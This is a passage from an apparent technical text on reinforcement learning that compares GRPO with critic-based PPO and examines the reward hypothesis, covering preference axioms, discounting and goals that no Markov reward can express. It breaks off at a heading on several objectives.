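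Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, every token of the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and every token of the others gets −0.58. If all four answers are correct, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

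After the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO, most open-source developers abandoned critics, which take extra memory and can be unreliable. Wei, Pu and colleagues compared the two approaches in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), using more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On maths problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points when each update used 4 or 16 answers. With 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. On longer tasks, in which a model runs commands on a computer, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at smaller batch sizes, and the methods tied at 2,048 attempts per update. Averaging over more answers reduces the random variation in GRPO's updates, but it can't remove the bias that an inaccurate critic adds to PPO's. A critic is therefore most useful when attempts are scarce or take a lot of computation. In one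 comparison on the computer tasks, PPO matched GRPO's score with about a quarter of the computing time.

Long tasks have brought critics back for practical reasons too. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, and some environments allow only one attempt. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) used a critic and a single attempt per prompt. Their model solved 29.8% of the problems in a software engineering benchmark, against 27.0% for an improved version of GRPO, and Z.ai adopted the method for its open model GLM-5.2. *Li²SAO* (2026) found that a simplified version of the method also beat GRPO on multi-step tasks. GRPO did better on single-answer reasoning, however, and an untrained critic held back early learning.

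However, training with a single attempt per prompt doesn't strictly require a critic. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the whole batch's average reward instead, and training remained stable for 6,000 updates on a small model and 1,450 on a larger one.

It is less clear how much current critics contribute beyond a good baseline. In principle, a critic can identify the token where an answer went wrong, which comparing whole answers can't do. But *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that PPO's critics distinguish between answers but largely fail to track how value changes within an answer. In the simulated control tasks that Wei and colleagues studied, using the critic only as a baseline worked almost exactly as well as light bootstrapping.

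Both Wei and colleagues and Hou and colleagues also train the critic on complete returns, as in Monte Carlo estimation. The critic's targets therefore don't depend on its own estimates, so the runaway growth in the example with w and 2w can't occur, even when the training data come from a slightly older version of the model. These methods do bootstrap when they estimate advantages, so an inaccurate critic can still push the policy in the wrong direction.

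## The reward hypothesis and the conditions under which it holds

The methods described so far take a reward function as given and look for the policy with the highest return. The reward hypothesis is that any goal can be put in this form. Richard Sutton stated it on a web page in 2004, writing that all our "goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximising the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. The computer scientist Michael Littman took up the hypothesis, and it also appears in the textbook.

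*Finite Markov Decision Processes* supports the reward hypothesis with examples. Researchers have trained robots to walk with a reward proportional to their forward motion, and the natural reward for chess is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. According to the chapter, expressing goals as a single number has worked well in practice, although it may look limiting. Such examples can't show that rewards cover all goals, though they do show that rewards are widely useful, and the chapter includes an exercise on finding clear exceptions.

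### What each phrase commits to

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) gave each phrase of the hypothesis a definite meaning so that they could prove results about it.

"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" takes "goals and purposes" to mean a preference relation over histories and lotteries on histories. A history is a finite record of what the agent observed and did at each step, and a lottery assigns a probability to each of several histories. Preferences have to cover lotteries because, when chance is involved, a policy usually can't guarantee a particular history. The preferences don't depend on the environment. Someone may prefer that a robot collect ten cans without needing a rescue than twelve cans with one, whichever office it works in. The office affects only how likely these histories are under each policy.

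"Cumulative sum" has to cover total, discounted and average reward. Bowling and colleagues therefore let the discount factor vary. Let t be a transition, meaning one observation and the action that follows it. Each transition has its own reward r(t) and its own discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, so three transitions in a row add up to

r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂) r(t₃)

If γ(t) is a constant below 1, this is the ordinary discounted return. If γ(t) is always 1, this is the plain sum of rewards. A factor of 0 marks the end of an episode.

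For tasks that never end, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its expected running total of reward is never lower. A policy with a higher average reward always ranks higher, but some pairs of policies can't be ranked. Suppose that, without discounting, one policy earns 2 on every odd step, and another earns 1 on the first step and 2 on every even step. Their running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, … and 1, 3, 3, 5, …, so the lead changes at every step. Bowling and colleagues describe their rule as one of several ways to handle infinite sequences, and a simple one.

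"Expected value" means that only the average of the possible sums matters, so a certain reward of 1 is as good as an even chance of 2 or 0. "Scalar" means that a self-driving taxi's safety, punctuality and energy use must all be measured on one scale. Because the agent "receives" the signal, the reward should be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest transition.

Bowling and colleagues take "well thought of" in the reward hypothesis to mean that the reward must rank all policies in the same order as the goal does. A weaker reading would require only that the reward and the goal share the same best policy, and far more goals satisfy it.

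### Expected utility and "reward is enough"

The reward hypothesis resembles an older result. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms ranks them by expected utility, where each outcome's utility is a number. If the outcomes are histories, each history has a utility, but these utilities need not be related. With two kinds of transition, there are 1,024 ten-step histories and so 1,024 utilities to specify. Under the reward hypothesis, a reward for each kind of transition and a discount factor are enough to calculate all of them.

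In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a different claim, that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". Lecture slides based on their paper, *Reward is Enough*, contrast this with the traditional approach of giving each ability its own goal, such as object recognition for perception. The slides add that "Interaction + Goals are enough" may be a better phrasing. A reply, *Reward is not enough* (2022), argues that the complexities of intelligent behaviour are more than details on top of reward maximisation, and that reinforcement learning is an incomplete framework for intelligence.

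Either claim could be true without the other. Every goal might correspond to some reward even if learning from rewards never produced much intelligence, and a robot might become very capable by learning from a reward for collecting cans even if some other goals had no corresponding reward. Bowling and colleagues connect the reward hypothesis to intelligence through John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If McCarthy was right and the reward hypothesis is true, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

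### Four axioms and a reward that depends on the past

Write A ≽ B if lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, and A ~ B if each is at least as good as the other. The lottery pA + (1−p)B leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are:

- Completeness: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Every pair has a ranking, which may be a tie.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
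- Independence: for every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides changes nothing.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p for which pA + (1−p)C ~ B. If a can is better than nothing and nothing is better than a rescue, then some gamble between a can and a rescue is exactly as good as nothing.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, explain independence with a coin that has landed but is still covered. If it shows heads, the result is C whatever one chooses. The choice matters only if it shows tails, and then it is simply a choice between A and B. (Independence and continuity both have well-known counterexamples, which come up with the goals that no Markov reward can express.)

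The axioms lead to a utility function. Suppose there is a best outcome and a worst one, and give them utilities of 1 and 0. By continuity, any other outcome x is exactly as good as some gamble between these two, and u(x) is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence lets one replace every outcome in a lottery by its equivalent gamble. The lottery then reduces to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best outcome equals the lottery's expected utility. So a better lottery always has a higher expected utility. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

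For histories, a convenient zero is the empty history ε, in which nothing has happened yet. Let h·t be the history h followed by transition t, and define the reward for t as the change in utility it makes:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When these rewards are added up along a history, the intermediate utilities cancel and the sum is the utility of the whole history. So if the reward may depend on the past, these four axioms are enough, and the hypothesis adds nothing to expected utility theory. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward can require a memory of everything that has happened, which both the agent and an observer may lack. The methods of the earlier sections also need a reward of the form r(s,a), so the state would have to contain the entire history.

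### Temporal γ-indifference

A Markov reward needs one more axiom, about how the present affects comparisons between futures. The axiom has to express how much better one future is than another. A preference relation contains no numbers, but comparisons between lotteries can express these differences. If ½A + ½D ~ ½B + ½C, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so A is better than B by as much as C is better than D. Lotteries with unequal probabilities can express that one difference is some multiple of another.

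Let t·A be the lottery A with transition t put in front of every history. Temporal γ-indifference requires that, for every transition t and all lotteries A and B,

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

In terms of utilities, this is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting t in front of any two futures therefore multiplies their difference in value by the same factor, γ(t). When γ(t) = 1, the axiom describes a fair coin toss between two futures, one of which must come after t. It makes no difference which one is delayed, even if one is much better.

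Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each transition such that u(ε) = 0,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

and lotteries with higher expected utility are better. The reward is unique except for its unit. They have also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

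The proof is short. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supplies u, with u(ε) = 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Now take temporal γ-indifference with A = h and B = ε. The term with u(ε) vanishes, leaving

u(t·h)/(1+γ(t)) = r(t)/(1+γ(t)) + γ(t) u(h)/(1+γ(t))

Multiplying by 1+γ(t) gives the recursion. Applying it to the rest of h, one transition at a time, gives the discounted sum. Conversely, suppose the recursion holds. Averaging it over the histories in a lottery A gives u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = r(t). The right-hand side doesn't depend on A, so the left-hand side is the same for any other lottery B, and rearranging gives the axiom.

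The theorem makes the hypothesis more precise by reducing it to the claim that all goals satisfy five conditions, but it doesn't show whether that claim is true. A single exception would refute it. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate argue that goals with several objectives or an aversion to risk are such exceptions.

### Building a reward from preferences

Here we set aside the robot's table and use only two kinds of step: a "can" step, in which the robot picks up a can, and a "wait" step, in which it stands still and nobody brings it one. The office manager likes quiet, so a wait step also has some value.

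Let the empty history have a utility of 0 and a can a utility of 1. The manager finds a wait exactly as good as a 20% chance of a can, so u(wait) = 0.2. The manager also finds a can exactly as good as a 10/11 chance of a wait followed by a can, with nothing otherwise, so u(wait, can) = 1.1. The recursion then gives

r(wait) = 0.2 and γ(wait) = (1.1 − 0.2)/1 = 0.9

The manager has not yet said anything about two waits in a row, but a Markov reward leaves no choice:

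u(wait, wait) = 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38

Two waits have to be exactly as good as a 38% chance of a can. No Markov reward can represent the preferences of a manager who values two waits at 0.4 because they seem worth twice as much as one, or at 0.5, perhaps because two quiet spells in a row are long enough for a phone call. A reward that depends on the history can still represent the 0.5 case by giving 0.2 for the first wait and 0.3 for the second.

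One more judgement completes the reward function. If two cans in a row are worth 1.9, then γ(can) is also 0.9. The utilities of all other histories follow, including the 1,024 with ten steps. For example, a can followed by a wait is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.18, more than the same two steps in the opposite order.

Bowling and colleagues turned this procedure into an algorithm. It finds each discount factor by asking about the same transition twice in a row:

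γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

The number of operations grows slightly faster than the number of transitions. The formula fails for a transition with a utility of zero, where one would have to ask about a different continuation, as with the wait and the can above. The algorithm also assumes that the axioms hold without checking them. If the manager valued two waits at 0.3, the algorithm would return γ(wait) = 0.5, which implies that a wait followed by a can is worth 0.7. The manager values that sequence at 1.1, but the algorithm would not detect the discrepancy because it does not query that value.

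### Discounting derived from preferences

In the theorem, the discount factor measures how much a transition shrinks the differences between the futures that follow it. This gives a reason for discounting that doesn't depend on convergence or interest rates. The theorem allows each transition its own factor, and these factors need not be equal. If the manager valued two cans at 2, γ(can) would be 1 while γ(wait) remained 0.9. No single γ would fit these preferences, even though they satisfy all five axioms.

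Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already reached this conclusion from different axioms. Pitis defines preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, and adds three axioms to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The most important is dynamic consistency, which requires that, once the next action is fixed, the agent ranks its later plans the same way before and after taking it. Together, the axioms imply a Bellman equation in which the discount factor depends on the state and action.

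Pitis uses an endless walk along a cliff to show how a fixed discount factor γ can misrepresent preferences. The walker can jump down between three parallel paths, one level at a time, but cannot climb back up. Staying on the low path forever has a utility of 100, staying on the high path 50, and staying on the middle path 0. Pitis also assigns utilities to routes that start higher up and end on the low path. With γ = 0.9, only one reward function reproduces the utilities of the best behaviour. Under it, staying on the high path has a value of −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which is the wrong order. The order is wrong for every other γ below 1 as well.

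The best behaviour does come out right, and Pitis proves that it always can. For preferences that satisfy the axioms and have an optimal policy, and for any γ below 1, the reward

R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γ E[U*(s′)]

makes the same policy optimal, where U* is the utility of acting optimally. On the weaker reading of "well thought of", then, a fixed discount factor is no obstacle. There are two drawbacks. Writing down this reward requires U*, so somebody has to solve the problem before posing it. And an agent that never finds the optimal policy, which is the normal case in large problems, may prefer the worse of two imperfect policies.

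The discount factor in this framework can exceed 1 for some actions, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering. Economists had earlier derived a similar equation in which the factor can't exceed 1. They assumed that every conceivable sequence of steps has a utility and that these utilities are bounded, which rules out a factor above 1 because any step could be repeated forever. Pitis objects that some sequences can't occur, such as a chess game in which every move is e4, and that an agent needs no preferences about them.

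Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh applied the approach to preferences over sequences of transitions. Their main axiom is memorylessness, under which the ranking of two futures that start from the same state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. So for any transition t, u(t·L) ranks lotteries L over the possible futures in the same order as u(L). Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero and their unit, so u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L) for some positive m(t).

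Undiscounted sums need a stronger axiom, called additivity. Suppose that waiting multiplies the value of what follows by a factor m(t) of 0.9. Differences between futures then shrink to 0.9 of their former size after a wait, so the past can change which gamble is preferred when those futures are part of a larger one. Additivity rules this out by forcing m(t) = 1. Temporal γ-indifference lies between memorylessness and additivity. Bowling and colleagues show that it amounts to memorylessness if the factor may be any positive number, and to additivity if the factor is always 1.

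### The agent's goal and the designer's

In the can example, the manager has the preferences, but the robot has to act on them. Bowling and colleagues treat two cases. In one, the preferences are about the agent's own observations, so the agent could compute the reward itself. In the other, a designer has preferences about what the designer observes and sends the agent a reward. The theorem holds in both cases if the histories are those of whoever has the preferences.

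A designer who sees more than the agent does can represent more goals. For example, if the manager who values two waits at 0.5 keeps a record that distinguishes the first wait from the second, the waits are different transitions and can have different rewards. A reward of 0.2 for the first and 1/3 for the second gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.5. This reward is Markov with respect to the manager's record. But a robot that sees only its battery level can't tell the two waits apart, so for the robot the reward depends on something hidden, as it did at the two identical doors.

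Varying discount factors cause a similar mismatch. The standard interface doesn't pass them to the agent, so Bowling and colleagues let the designer send rewards that are already discounted, which the agent adds up. The sums are correct, but the reward for the same can is now 1 on the first step and 0.9 after a wait.

### Are all outcomes comparable?

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question the completeness axiom, which seems the mildest of the axioms because it allows ties. They count the reward hypothesis as one of the three dogmas, though they admit that the word is too harsh for an openly stated hypothesis. Their objection comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as happiness and justice can be compared at all. The same problem arises with more ordinary things, such as a walk on the beach and eating breakfast.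 Chang notes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. But a reward function puts every pair of experiences on one scale.

Calling such pairs equal doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the manager can't rank a silent morning against a spotless office. If the two were equal, adding one extra can to the second option would make it better, so if the manager is still undecided after the extra can, they were not equal. Numbers can't represent this indecision, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater.

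Chang's remark about the stick suggests a partial answer. Things may become comparable once there is a purpose, and a designer who gives a robot a task has supplied one. Completeness is therefore a reasonable assumption for collecting cans or playing chess. But the hypothesis covers all goals, and the more general an agent's job, the less likely it is to have a single purpose that settles comparisons. Pitis makes the related point that people first used MDPs for particular tasks, such as replacing equipment, and nobody had shown that MDPs suit preferences in general.

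The choices an agent has to make don't necessarily reveal a ranking, because picking one of two options doesn't show that it was better or equally good. Treating unranked options as interchangeable can also go wrong. A manager who did so could swap a spotless office with an extra can for a silent morning, then swap the silent morning for a spotless office without the extra can. Each swap looks acceptable, but the manager ends up worse off. Refusing anything worse than an option already given up would prevent this, but that rule depends on the history, and a Markov reward can't depend on the history.

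The completeness axiom can be dropped. Robert Aumann, who criticised it in 1962 for demanding too much of the person with the preferences, showed that a utility function can still give the better of two ranked lotteries the higher number. However, the function also orders the unranked pairs. A reward based on it would lead the agent to good choices where the goal ranks the options, and to definite but arbitrary choices elsewhere.

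Transitivity is easier to defend. Bowling and colleagues say that no coherent goal can contain a cycle. If A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, then whichever the agent achieves, another would have been better, so there is nothing to maximise. This argument works for one person's goal, but a group can produce a cycle even if every member is consistent. If three managers rank three arrangements in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward can't represent these majority preferences, so a designer who wants a reward must combine the rankings in some other way.

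In psychology, Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others found that people's behaviour often departs from the von Neumann–Morgenstern model. Bowling and colleagues answer that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. Their answer works for people who have a clear goal and pursue it badly. It is less convincing when the only evidence of a goal is a person's choices between options, as in the manager's judgements about lotteries, because those choices may be inconsistent too.

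### What a reward of 7 means

If a reward function exists only because some preferences satisfy the axioms, its numbers have no meaning apart from those preferences. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) develops this idea by comparing rewards with language. "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and "The neighbor's cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but have the same meaning. Similarly, rewards and the rules for adding them up are the syntax of a goal, and the preference over policies they represent is its meaning.

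In the can example, the reward of 0.2 for a wait is meaningful only relative to the reward of 1 for a can and the utility of 0 for the empty history. Together, these numbers mean that a wait is as good as a 20% chance of a can. Rewards of 7 for a wait and 35 for a can, with the same discount factors, would mean the same thing.

Abel and Ho use "the same meaning" in two senses. They mostly take the meaning to be the ranking of all policies, but when they discuss ways of rewriting a reward function, they count the meaning as preserved if the optimal behaviour is unchanged. The cliff walk's fixed-γ reward preserves the meaning only in the second sense, because it keeps the optimal behaviour but reverses the order of two other policies.

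The distinction also explains why one should combine goals before working out behaviour. Abel and Ho describe a rat that in one situation wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, and in another wants the big piece and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best path. Averaging the two paths might send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones, whereas a rat with the combined goal would collect all three.

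The choice among representations with the same meaning depends on which is convenient to compute. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which helps explain their popularity. Abel and Ho list eleven ways of specifying goals, including average reward, constraints and temporal logic, and rate most of them as more expressive than Markov rewards. They leave open whether to begin with the reward or the preferences. Designers have usually begun with the reward, which commits them to all five axioms before anyone has checked that the goal satisfies them. Preferences may not be fundamental either, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan describe them as just another language for goals.

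### Axioms for policies that choose at random

Multiplying all rewards by 35 leaves the goal unchanged only if the agent maximises expected return and nothing else. Many methods add a bonus for acting unpredictably and use a softmax policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βq(s,a)). Better actions are more likely, every action has some chance of being chosen, and a larger β concentrates probability on the best actions. Such a policy maximises the average action value plus H(π)/β, where the entropy H(π) = −Σ_a π(a | s) ln π(a | s) measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions.

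When the robot's battery is low, its action values from q* are 12.41 for recharging, 12.17 for waiting and 11.29 for searching. (The full method would also include later entropy bonuses in these values.) With β = 1, the softmax probabilities are 0.47, 0.37 and 0.15. The average action value is 12.15, and the entropy bonus adds 1.01, so the state's value is 13.16, which is higher than the value of its best action. This violates independence, which requires the value of a random choice to equal the average value of its outcomes.

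Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, published in July, removes the conflict by separating chance from choice. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply only to chance events in the environment. Other axioms govern the agent's own choices:

- The relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, so adding or removing a third action leaves it unchanged.
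- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable.
- Better actions are more likely, and improving an action never makes the state worth less.

Pitis proves that with three or more actions and discount factors below 1, these conditions hold exactly when the policy is softmax for some β and the value of a state is (1/β) ln Σ_a exp(βq(s,a)). The robot example is consistent with this result. Removing the option of searching would lower the state's value by 0.168 to 12.99, and the probability of searching is 1 − e^(−0.168) = 0.154.

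On this account, the entropy bonus is the value of being able to choose an outcome rather than having it imposed. Pitis acknowledges that the axioms don't explain why this ability should have value. An office manager who cares only about cans gets an average of 12.15 from the random choice but could have had 12.41. Pitis also proves that the return without the bonus never falls as β rises. Exploration and robustness are good practical reasons for randomness, but they don't require the softmax formula in particular.

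The axioms also give the wrong result when several actions are nearly the same. Suppose a language model can choose from eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax treats them as eleven separate options and gives the ten paraphrases together 91% of the probability.

The axioms don't determine β, and doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. The size of a reward therefore does matter in these methods, but only relative to β. Similarly, the common way of training language models on human feedback subtracts a penalty when the model departs from an earlier version of itself, and only the ratio of the reward's scale to the penalty's weight affects the result. Pitis points out that developers who tune both therefore need to tune only one.

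## Goals that no Markov reward can express

A Markov reward can represent a goal only if the goal satisfies five axioms, and some natural goals break at least one. If a goal breaks only temporal γ-indifference, a reward that depends on the history still represents it, and adding the relevant history to the state makes that reward Markov. If a goal breaks one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, no reward ranks all policies correctly, even one that depends on the full history.

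### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who knows the environment and wants a reward function that conveys a task to an agent, Bob. They let the task take three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies. All of them must have the same return from the starting state, and every other policy must have a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each beats every unacceptable policy.
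- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. Alice could mark some policies as great, some as good and some as bad.
- An ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (Abel et al., 2021) considers only deterministic policies and treats γ as part of the environment. It defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories, and proves that for each of these forms there are an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses. One such task tells a robot on a grid to keep moving in any one direction. If "always north" and "always east" are both optimal, then north and east are both optimal moves wherever the two paths cross, so a policy that switches between them there is also optimal, even though it breaks the instruction.

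### Policies that behave identically

In one of their two-state counterexamples, the agent never leaves its starting state, but Alice cares about what it would do in the other state. The same happens to the can-collecting robot if it starts with a low battery and waits. Its battery never becomes high, so "search on high, wait on low" and "always wait" have equal returns under every reward function. If Alice accepts only the first policy, no reward function can express her task.

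Bowling and colleagues reply that this isn't a preference about outcomes. They define goals as preferences over histories, so policies that produce the same histories must rank equally. The task therefore violates one of their assumptions about what a goal is, but none of the five axioms. They also object to defining goals by policies in general, because the agent would then only have to carry out the given policy, which takes little intelligence.

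The reply is convincing if the battery stays low. Alice might care about the robot's behaviour on a full battery because a colleague sometimes charges it by hand. In that case the transition table is wrong because it omits those charges. Once it includes them, the two policies produce different histories, and a reward can distinguish them.

### Different actions in the two states

The other counterexample is harder to dismiss. Suppose a robot alternates between two offices and collects either cans or paper in each. Alice wants it to collect cans in one office and paper in the other, but she doesn't mind which is which. Let c₁ and p₁ be the rewards for cans and paper in the first office, and c₂ and p₂ those in the second. Starting from the first office, the four policies have these returns:

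| First office | Second office | Acceptable | Return × (1−γ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cans | paper | yes | c₁ + γp₂ |
| paper | cans | yes | p₁ + γc₂ |
| cans | cans | no | c₁ + γc₂ |
| paper | paper | no | p₁ + γp₂ |

Whatever the four rewards are, the returns of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as the returns of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than both of the others. Abel and colleagues point out that changing γ or the transition probabilities doesn't help.

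Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to temporal γ-indifference, under which an earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures but never reverse it. Alice's preferences violate this condition because she prefers that the robot collect paper in the second office if it has just collected cans, and cans if it has just collected paper.

A Markov reward can express this goal if the state includes the last item collected. Alice can then give a reward of 1 whenever the robot collects something different from last time. At γ = 0.9, the acceptable policies have a return of 9 and the other two have a return of 0.

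### Finding a reward when one exists

For a known environment, Abel and colleagues give algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that there is none. They rely on the fact that a policy's return is linear in the rewards:

v_π(s₀) = Σ_s,a d_π(s,a) r(s,a)

Here d_π(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. These numbers don't depend on the rewards, so every requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the largest margin. If that margin is zero, no reward expresses the task, as with the two offices.

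For a set of acceptable policies, the program only needs to compare them with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. By the policy improvement theorem, a series of single-state improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one, which has to be acceptable. The series must pass through a neighbour, which is at least as good as the starting policy. So if every acceptable policy beats all the neighbours, it also beats all the other unacceptable policies.

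The algorithms run in polynomial time if rewards can be any number. If rewards can take only a limited set of values, finding a reward function that gives a required ordering of policies is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists.

Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by generating small environments, usually with four states, three actions and γ = 0.95, and drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less similar to one another, and it was higher under the looser criterion. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside specially built examples. But few designers would want a random set of policies, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real goals can't be expressed as a reward.

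They also trained a Q-learning agent on a four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire, where 35% of moves slip sideways. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. With the reward from the linear program, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy, whereas the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. However, Alice had to know the acceptable policies beforehand, which reinforcement learning normally makes unnecessary.

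### A limit on an average

Many practical goals require maximising one quantity while limiting another. Suppose a robot should collect as many cans as possible on average while staying within its energy budget on average. Let r₁ be the number of cans collected and r₂ the energy left in the budget. The goal is then to maximise the expected r₁ while keeping the expected r₂ at or above 0.

The outcome (r₁, r₂) = (0, 0) is better than (10, −1), which is not allowed. Mixing each of them half and half with (0, 1) gives averages of (0, 0.5) and (5, 0). Both are allowed, and the mixture containing (10, −1) collects more cans, so the order reverses, which violates the independence axiom.

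Continuity fails as well. The outcome (1, 0) is better than (0, 0), which is better than (10, −1), so continuity requires some gamble between (1, 0) and (10, −1) to be exactly as good as (0, 0). But if the gamble includes any chance of (10, −1), the average energy left over is negative, which is not allowed. If it includes none, the result is (1, 0), which is better than (0, 0).

Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show violations of both independence and continuity. Adding information to the state doesn't make such goals expressible, because even a reward that depends on the whole history ranks policies by the expected utility of their histories, and any such ranking satisfies both axioms.

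The usual substitute is a penalty, which combines the two rewards into r₁ + λr₂. Suppose that each day the robot can work hard, for (10, −1), or rest, for (0, 1). The best allowed policy does each half the time and averages (5, 0). With a penalty, working is worth 10 − λ and resting is worth λ. If λ is below 5, the robot always works and breaks the limit. If λ is above 5, it always rests and earns none of the first reward. At exactly 5, all policies are equally good, so nothing favours the intended one.

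The Bellman optimality equation fails here because the best action depends on what would have happened under other chance outcomes, as well as on what has happened and what may happen next. Whether the robot may exceed its energy limit today depends partly on how much energy it would have saved if a random event had turned out differently, and that information is in neither the state nor the history.

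A designer could instead subtract a fixed amount of reward for every run that exceeds the energy budget. The resulting preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the reward is Markov if the state includes the remaining energy. But this is a different goal, because enough extra cans would justify a small chance of exceeding the budget.

### Risk

An agent that maximises expected return is indifferent to risk. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of someone who prefers a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually describe such preferences with a utility function that rises more slowly as the return grows, such as the square root. With this function, the certain 5 has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of √11/2 ≈ 1.66.

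The best choice now depends on how much reward the agent has already collected. If it has collected 100, the safe option has a utility of √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble has an expected utility of (√111 + √100)/2 ≈ 10.27, so the gamble becomes the better choice. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of utility can't come from a Markov reward with a fixed γ of at least 0.5. If two such rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their returns can differ only in their zero point and scale, so one return can't be the square root of the other.

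The theorem also covers runs that may be impossible in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the state records the history, and a reward can represent any utility. Skalse and Abate object that the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and that the reward would not work in a different environment. A more general solution is to include the running total in the state and set the reward to the change in that total's square root. This works because a square-root utility satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and violates only temporal γ-indifference.

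Bowling and colleagues use a different measure of risk, the average total minus a penalty on its variance. In their example, chance first gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the two first rewards are equally likely and the penalty is three times the variance, the scores are:

| Choice after a 0 | Choice after a 1 | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
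|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, as it is for any penalty above twice the variance. An agent must remember the first reward to follow this policy.

Bowling and colleagues attribute this to temporal γ-indifference and say that a richer state overcomes it. It does for the best policy: if the state includes the first reward, a new reward of 1 for choosing the opposite makes the intended policy optimal. But no reward can reproduce the full ranking of policies, because the ranking also violates independence. For example, an agent that chooses 1 after a 0 and tosses a coin after a 1 mixes two policies that score 1 and 0.75. Its expected utility would have to lie between theirs, but it scores 0.69, lower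 than both.

Memory also doesn't restore the Bellman equation for this goal. Suppose the first reward was 1 and the agent plans again from there. Choosing 1 now guarantees a total of 2 with no variance, which scores 2, whereas choosing 0 scores 1. So the agent would abandon the plan that was best at the start.

### Several objectives

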